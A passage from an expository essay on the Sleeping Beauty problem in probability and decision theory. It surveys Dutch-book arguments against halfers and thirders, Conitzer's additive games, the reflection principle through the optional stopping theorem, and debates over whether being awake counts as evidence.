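Briggs's 2010 paper turned this pairing into a general result about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each fair by a person's own credences but together guarantee that person a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had constructed one against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on Tails and loses 15 on Heads. At each waking, she takes one that wins 10 on Heads and loses 10 on Tails. A causal halfer considers every bet fair, yet she ends up losing 5 however the coin lands. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she expects to lose 20 in total on it if the coin landed Tails. Briggs found a different Dutch book against evidential thirders, and proved that none can be made against causal thirders or evidential halfers. If no other consideration applies, we can't use bets to work out what Beauty should believe until we know how she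 should make decisions.

Winkler writes that Vincent Conitzer refuted Briggs. The refutation is a Dutch book in Conitzer (2015), *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, and it uses a different experiment. Beauty wakes on both days, again with amnesia in between. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bets are:

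- On Sunday, she wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 if it isn't.
- At each waking in a white or black room, she loses 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins 9 if it isn't.

If she accepts all the bets, she loses 2 in every case. If Tuesday is grey, she makes the waking bet once, so her total is 22 − 24 = −2. Otherwise she makes it twice, so her total is −20 + 18 = −2.

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four combinations of tosses remain, each with one white waking, so halfers and thirders can agree that they are equally likely. In two of them Tuesday's room isn't grey. A causal Beauty values the waking bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24, which is −2, and refuses. An evidential Beauty sees no relevant difference between white and black rooms, so she takes accepting here as a sign that she accepts in a black room as well. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or +4,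 so she accepts and takes the loss. She goes wrong because the white walls rule out black then grey, the one sequence in which accepting in a black room loses her money. She could avoid this by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one, but Conitzer finds this hard to believe when the two situations are otherwise the same.

"Refuted" is still too strong. Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. This holds in the original problem, so the evidential halfer is still safe there. The coloured-rooms example also works against evidential thirders, and Conitzer says the fault seems to lie with evidential decision theory, not halfing. The result hurts halfers indirectly, because those who adopted that theory to escape Hitchcock's bets now have to defend it on other grounds.

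### Bets that add up and bets that don't

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer asks when winnings are a guide to credence. One example involves no coin. Beauty wakes three times, with amnesia, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it every time. Suppose she assumes that her other two choices match each other. Then pressing Right now earns her an extra $100, whichever button she presses the other times. If she follows causal decision theory, she therefore always presses Right and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Nobody disputes her credences, so they can't explain why she gets less. She gets less because the value of each choice depends on the others, and she has no way to coordinate them.

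Conitzer therefore restricts the test to additive games. In these, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and each choice adds the same amount to her total whatever she chooses at other wakings. Winkler's bet is additive. Conitzer proves that a causal thirder gets the highest possible expected total in every additive game, and that a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. Seen from Sunday, the Heads waking, the Tails Monday waking and the Tails Tuesday waking each have a 1/2 probability of happening, so Beauty should give equal weight to what she could win at each. The thirder does this by giving each a credence of 1/3, while the causal halfer, with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, gives too little weight to the Tails wakings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, gets a similar result for a Beauty who stakes fractions of her wealth and wants it to grow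 as fast as possible in the long run. She is safe from Dutch books if she is a thirder but not if she is a halfer.

Quanta Magazine's jellybean puzzle shows how a thirder can go wrong when payoffs don't add up. At each waking Beauty takes one bean from bag H or bag T, and at the end she must eat every bean she has taken. If the coin landed Heads, bag H holds seven jellybeans and bag T seven poisoned pills. If it landed Tails, bag H holds one jellybean and six pills, and bag T six jellybeans and one pill. After Tails she needs two good beans to survive, so her chances at the two wakings multiply. Always choosing H gives

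1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1/7 × 1/7) = 25/49,

or 51%. Always choosing T gives 1/2 × (6/7 × 6/7), which is 18/49 or 37%. But a thirder who puts 1/3 and 2/3 into these sums in place of the halves gets 35% for H and 49% for T, and picks the wrong bag.

She makes the same error as the evidential thirder. She doubles the weight of Tails because it brings two wakings, then also multiplies the chances at both wakings. A causal thirder can avoid this error. If she planned on Sunday to take H and trusts herself to do so, switching to T at one waking would cut her estimated chance of surviving from 51/147 to 12/147, so she keeps to H. If she expected to choose T at the other waking, T would look better now, which is the coordination problem again. Quanta Magazine also gives a variant in which T is the right bag. Beauty goes through the experiment every week for months and faces the bags only once, at her hundredth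 waking. Her survival then depends on a single waking, which is about as likely as any other to follow Heads, so she should use the thirder's odds.

Even for additive games, Conitzer doesn't think the proof settles what Beauty should believe. The proof judges her choices by the total she could expect on Sunday. A halfer can reply that once she is awake, she should do what looks best by her present beliefs, even if that conflicts with maximizing the Sunday total. Thirders have the "nice property" that the two goals agree, but a determined halfer may prefer the conflict to giving up the principle that Beauty learned nothing by waking. A halfer can also reject causal decision theory, as Zhang (2026) does in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*. One of Zhang's reasons is that causal reasoning is normally for cases where the facts that matter are already fixed, but on Monday Beauty's other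 choice still lies in the future. Zhang doesn't address the bets in the coloured rooms.

Conitzer tries to devise a cleaner test by imagining a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and gets her winnings immediately, in chocolate. Her other wakings wouldn't matter to her, so her choices would follow directly from her current beliefs. But we would already need to know what probability she should give to Heads to say which bets she should accept.

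## How can Beauty's credence change if she knew she would be woken?

The results about bets don't explain why Beauty should change her mind. The halfers' information argument is that she learns nothing by waking, because she always knew she would be woken. This argument appeals even to some who eventually reject it. Rosenthal (2008), in *A mathematical analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem*, defends one third but admits that his first reaction was one half.

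The halfers' other main argument is that if Beauty's credence in heads will be 1/3 when she wakes, it should already be 1/3 on Sunday. This argument rests on the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to this principle, if you foresee having a certain credence later, you should have it now.

### When a foreseen change is reasonable

Winkler regards the reflection principle as mostly a special case of the optional stopping theorem. According to this theorem, a gambler in a fair game can't improve his expected winnings by choosing when to quit, as long as he decides using only what he knows at the time. (Quitting just before his first loss would work, but he would have to see the future.) The credences of anyone who conditionalizes behave like the gambler's money, in that they don't rise or fall on average, as with Charlie's shades. So if you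 follow a rule you can carry out for when to check your credence, the credence you find will on average equal today's. If you know that you will find 1/3 every time, your credence should already be 1/3.

A rule of this kind is a stopping time. Neither "Check on Monday" nor "Check at my first waking" is a stopping time for Beauty, because when she wakes she can't tell whether it is Monday or whether she has been woken before.

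Winkler shows with a story about snow that this can happen without any memory loss. In Fred's town, a loud siren sounds at exactly 7:00 a.m. if snow has closed the schools. Fred wakes much earlier, has no clock, and gives a snow day a probability of 1/2. As the silence continues, his credence falls. Suppose that by 6:59 his sense of time alone would make him think it equally likely that 7:00 has or hasn't passed. Ignoring the silence, he would have four equally likely cases:

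- before 7:00, snow day
- before 7:00, no snow day
- after 7:00, snow day
- after 7:00, no snow day

The silence rules out "after 7:00, snow day". Only one of the other three cases has a snow day, so his credence is 1/3.

Fred knew when he woke that his credence would be lower at 6:59, but he had no reason to lower it at once, because he can't recognize when it is 6:59. He can recognize the moment when it becomes light enough to see his dresser. Suppose that moment is equally likely to fall before or after 7:00. Then he has a 1/4 chance of having heard the siren by that moment and being certain of a snow day, and a 3/4 chance of having a credence of 1/3. His average credence at that moment is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/2, as the theorem requires.

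Winkler credits Arntzenius with a caveat about the 1/3. Fred can't know in advance what probabilities he will give at 6:59 to different times, or he could use them to tell the time. The exact figure therefore depends on an assumption about his sense of time, but the example only requires that his credence fall.

Winkler cites Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) for the general point. *Stopping to Reflect* replies to examples that Arntzenius raised against conditionalization and reflection. Schervish and colleagues consider someone who conditionalizes and never loses information, but for whom "later" is not a stopping time.

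Fred's case shows that a foreseen change of credence isn't absurd in itself. It doesn't show that Beauty's credence should change, because the silence Fred hears is plainly evidence against a snow day, and halfers deny that Beauty has anything comparable. But the theorem also counts against Lewisian halfers. If the experimenters always tell Beauty the day, "when I hear that it is Monday" is a stopping time that is sure to arrive, so her credence in Heads at that point should match her Sunday credence of 1/2. Thirders and double-halfers assign 1/2 at that point, but a Lewisian knows on Sunday that her credence will be 2/3.

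A predictable change of mind can also cost money. By a well-known result, only people who plan to conditionalize can escape Dutch books. Milano (2022), in *Bayesian Beauty*, observes that thirders appear to violate both conditionalization and reflection and still escape them. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, argues that thirders don't escape. On Sunday, a thirder accepts a bet that wins $8 on Heads and loses $7 on Tails. If she then accepts a bet on Monday that loses $9 on Heads and wins $6 on Tails, she loses $1 overall however the coin lands.

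If the experimenters made the second offer only on Monday, she could infer the day from it, so Schwarz has them make it at every waking and pay the $6 once, provided she accepts both times. A causal thirder will accept if she is at least 3/4 sure that, given Tails, she also accepts at the other waking. If she expects to refuse there, she refuses now and avoids the sure loss. This is the same coordination problem as in the jellybean case, so it is weak evidence against her credence.

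### Is being awake news?

Thirders disagree among themselves about the information argument. Elga concedes that Beauty gets no new information but holds that her credence changes anyway. Winkler lists Hitchcock and Monton as agreeing with Elga, along with the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, who gave a thirder argument in 1997. Monton explains the change as a loss of information, since on Sunday Beauty knew what day it was. Others, including Dorr, Horgan and the later Arntzenius, say that "I am awake now" is new information. Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, puts Hitchcock in this group instead. Winkler sides with those who count being awake as new information, and answers two objections.

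One objection, like Bradley's to Dorr, is that Beauty can't learn anything from being awake because she could never have noticed being asleep. Winkler replies that if she wakes on Tuesday and the experimenters tell her the day, she learns that the coin landed Tails, although after Heads she would have slept through Tuesday and might never have found out. Likewise, Alice learns that her sleeping pill failed when she wakes in the middle of the night. These examples don't fully answer the objection, because Beauty might have heard "Monday" instead, and Alice might have woken only in the morning. The game in June from Ackermans is a closer match, because the player either survives or never learns anything again. Surviving is still evidence in that game.

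Winkler finds more persuasive the objection that being conscious is informative only if you know *when* you are conscious. To answer it, he imagines a display in Beauty's bedroom that counts the days since the Chicxulub asteroid impact. She wakes and reads 24,120,373,498. She doesn't know which day of the week that is, but she now knows that she is awake on that day, which she didn't know on Sunday.

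The number is also evidence about the coin. Suppose that on Sunday she thought this number equally likely to be Monday's or Tuesday's. After Heads she would see it only if it was Monday's, but after Tails she would see it either way. She is therefore twice as likely to see it after Tails, so her credence in Heads drops to 1/3. Any other number would have had the same effect, so it is odd to think that she needs to read one. Halfers can reply that the display changes the problem, and Winkler acknowledges that in some frameworks, including Halpern's, any device that measures time changes the answer.

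### "At least once" and "now"

Much of this dispute depends on whether Beauty learns "I am awake at least once" or "I am awake now". On Sunday she was already certain of the first statement, but the second refers to a particular moment. The difference is easier to see if waking is uncertain. Suppose that each planned waking happens only with probability c, independently of the other. The probability of at least one waking is c after Heads and 2c − c² after Tails, so

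P(H | awake at least once) = c / (c + 2c − c²) = 1/(3 − c).

For "I am awake now", start with four equally likely cases, Heads or Tails on Monday or Tuesday. Beauty is awake with probability c in three of them and is never awake in Heads-and-Tuesday, so

P(H | awake now) = c / (c + c + c) = 1/3.

| Chance of each planned waking | Heads, given "awake at least once" | Heads, given "awake now" |
|---|---|---|
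| 0.01 | 0.334 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 0.476 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1/3 |

The philosopher Roger White used this generalized problem in 2006 to challenge thirders. As Walleghem sets out the calculation, White conditions on Beauty being woken at least once and gets a credence in Heads of 1/(3 − c), which rises to 1/2 in the original problem, where waking is certain. On this view, waking is weaker evidence the more you expected it, and no evidence if you were sure of it. Thirders have to say that waking favours Tails just as strongly when it was certain as when its chance was one in a hundred. Horgan argued that this consequence is correct. It is less strange than it sounds, because c lowers the chance of every planned waking equally. Waking favours Tails because Tails has two planned wakings, either of which could be happening now.

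The same formula applies if Beauty is certain to be woken but some detail of each waking is uncertain. Suppose she has indigestion on any given waking with probability c, independently of the other waking, and has it now. If she learns "I wake with indigestion at least once", her credence in Heads should again be 1/(3 − c). The details of a real waking are together so improbable that c is tiny and her credence is very close to 1/3. But if the two Tails wakings had to match in every detail, she would have indigestion on both or neither. The probability of having it at least once would then be c whichever way the coin landed, and her credence would be 1/2.

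Winkler reports the claim by Cisewski and colleagues that 1/2, 1/3 and everything in between are defensible, depending on whether Beauty's total knowledge, including her degree of indigestion, is exactly the same on both days. He objects in a footnote that their first equation gives the probability that she witnesses an event at least once during the experiment, when she should condition on witnessing it at a particular time. If she does that, the indigestion makes no difference and the answer is 1/3. The footnote identifies where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't argue that conditioning on a particular time is the right choice.

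Rosenthal tries to reach 1/3 with ordinary conditional probability, by adding a dime that Beauty can't see. If the experimenters' coin lands Tails, they set the dime to show heads on Monday and tails on Tuesday. If it lands Heads, they toss the dime. Suppose they tell her that the dime is showing heads. She was certain to be woken with the dime showing heads if the coin landed Tails, but had only a 1/2 chance of this if it landed Heads, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3. The same holds if they tell her that the dime is showing tails. Rosenthal concludes that her credence should be 1/3 even if they tell her nothing, since a hidden dime can't affect what she ought to believe.

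The last step also relies on "now". After Tails, Beauty has one waking with the dime heads up and one with it tails up, so she needs "the dime is showing heads now" and "the dime is showing tails now" to have alternatives she can average over. A halfer who conditions only on "at least once" can therefore stay at 1/2 while the dime is hidden. But she knows she will move to 1/3 when she looks at it, whichever side she sees, and "when I look" *is* a stopping time. Conitzer found the same pattern in his example of the two matching coins, and called it an "egregious violation" of the reflection principle. A Lewisian halfer avoids this problem by staying at 1/2 even when she can see the dime. She divides her credence in Heads equally between the two ways the dime could have landed, so seeing either side rules out half of that credence and one of the two Tails wakings.

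Halfers can also reject the starting point of the "now" calculation, which treats Heads-and-Tuesday as a possibility that Beauty rules out by being awake. Pust denies that this case can have any positive probability for her, because she would be unconscious in it. If he is right, she has only three cases from the start, and waking rules out none of them. Schwarz, although a halfer, disagrees with Pust because Beauty could be dreaming on Tuesday, as she does in Ackermans's argument.

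### A visitor who finds her awake

An outsider can give Heads-and-Tuesday a positive probability. Walleghem imagines a visitor, Prince Probability, who comes to the laboratory without knowing what day it is. In a simple version, he is equally likely to come on Monday or Tuesday, at the hour when Beauty would be awake if the experimenters woke her that day. Of the four equally likely cases, he would find her asleep only in Heads-and-Tuesday. If he finds her awake, his credence in Heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3. In Walleghem's own version, he might arrive at any moment in the 48 hours. Finding her awake still lowers his credence to 1/3, while finding her asleep raises it slightly, to 0.505 if each waking lasts an hour.

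Halfers can accept all of this about the prince. But once he and Beauty are in the same room, they can tell each other everything they know. His arrival doesn't seem to give her any evidence about the coin, since he was equally likely to turn up at any of her possible wakings. Walleghem takes this to suggest that her credence should already have been 1/3 before he came in.

A halfer who conditions on "at least once" would treat the visit as evidence and move to 1/3. But after Tails exactly one of the two wakings has no visitor, so she would also move to 1/3 if nobody came, just as with the dime. A Lewisian halfer stays at 1/2 and disagrees with the prince. The philosopher John Pittard, himself a halfer, uses his own variation of the problem to argue that halfers must accept such disagreements. He calls this view "robust perspectivalism", which Winkler explains as the claim that two people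 can rationally disagree even when their arguments are identical.

A halfer can point out that the prince might have found Beauty asleep, while she could never have found herself asleep. But they both know about this difference, and it is hard to see why it should still matter once they have shared their evidence. The halfer can accept their disagreement without contradiction, but it seems harder to accept than the thirder's foreseen change of credence, which happens even on Fred's ordinary morning.

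### Must Beauty believe what her evidence supports?

Schwarz defends one half even though he accepts the argument from four equal cases and agrees that Beauty's evidence supports one third. He thinks rational belief depends on what Beauty believed before and on the best policy for updating those beliefs, as well as on her present evidence, and that many arguments for one third overlook this.

If Beauty could keep track of time perfectly, she would wake on Monday certain that it was Monday and still give Heads 1/2. But after Tails the experimenters reset her mind, so on Tuesday she will have whatever beliefs her policy gave her on Monday. If that policy made her certain that it was Monday, she would be badly wrong on Tuesday. Schwarz therefore wants her to choose the policy that is most accurate on average over the wakings it produces, which in his version of the problem leads to the Lewisian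 credences.

Schwarz argues for averaging with a case that involves no memory loss. Tonight a machine will copy a sleeping traveller to one moon if a coin lands Heads and to two moons if it lands Tails. If we sum accuracy, each copy should wake with a credence of 2/3 in Tails. By the same reasoning, someone unsure whether people constantly split, as they do in many-worlds quantum mechanics, should become more and more confident that they do, without any evidence for it. Schwarz finds this implausible and adds that it violates reflection. But the optional stopping theorem lends little support to his argument here, because it is about a single sequence of credences and the traveller may become two people.

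In the blog post *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz takes up a question from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about what Beauty should believe once the experiment is over. The intuitive answer is 1/2, so thirders have to explain why her credence goes from 1/2 to 1/3 and back. They can say that she will be awake on Wednesday however the coin landed, so being awake no longer favours Tails. The comparison with copying suggests 2/3, because after Tails the Monday copy has no later self. Schwarz thinks the comparison fails here and prefers 1/2. He can derive 1/2 if Beauty chooses her policy by evidential decision theory, but he isn't sure how to derive it by causal decision theory.

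Ackermans replies that averaging makes Beauty's answer depend on Wednesday wakings, which should be irrelevant because on Monday and Tuesday she knows that it isn't Wednesday. Her answer therefore changes with the wording of the amnesia. If the experimenters erase Monday from her memory even after Heads, she wakes on Wednesday remembering only Sunday and uses her Sunday policy again. Her accuracy after Heads is then an average over Monday and Wednesday, which halves the weight of the Monday waking and changes her answer from 1/2 to 1/3. Winkler's version, like Elga's, erases every waking, which adds a Wednesday after Tails as well and makes the answer 3/7.

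In a more extreme example from Ackermans, Tails leads to a million wakings, and Beauty immediately learns the day on all but the first two. When she doesn't know the day, she is in the same position as in the original problem. But averaging spreads the weight of Tails over a million wakings, and on nearly all of them she is certain to be right anyway. The best policy therefore gives Heads a credence of about 0.999998 when she doesn't know the day. The repaired version of the theory avoids this by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, but Ackermans doubts there is a good reason to average at all. As with the additive bets, each of the three original wakings is equally likely from Sunday's point of view. If Beauty wants her future beliefs to be accurate, it seems all three should count equally, which gives 1/3.
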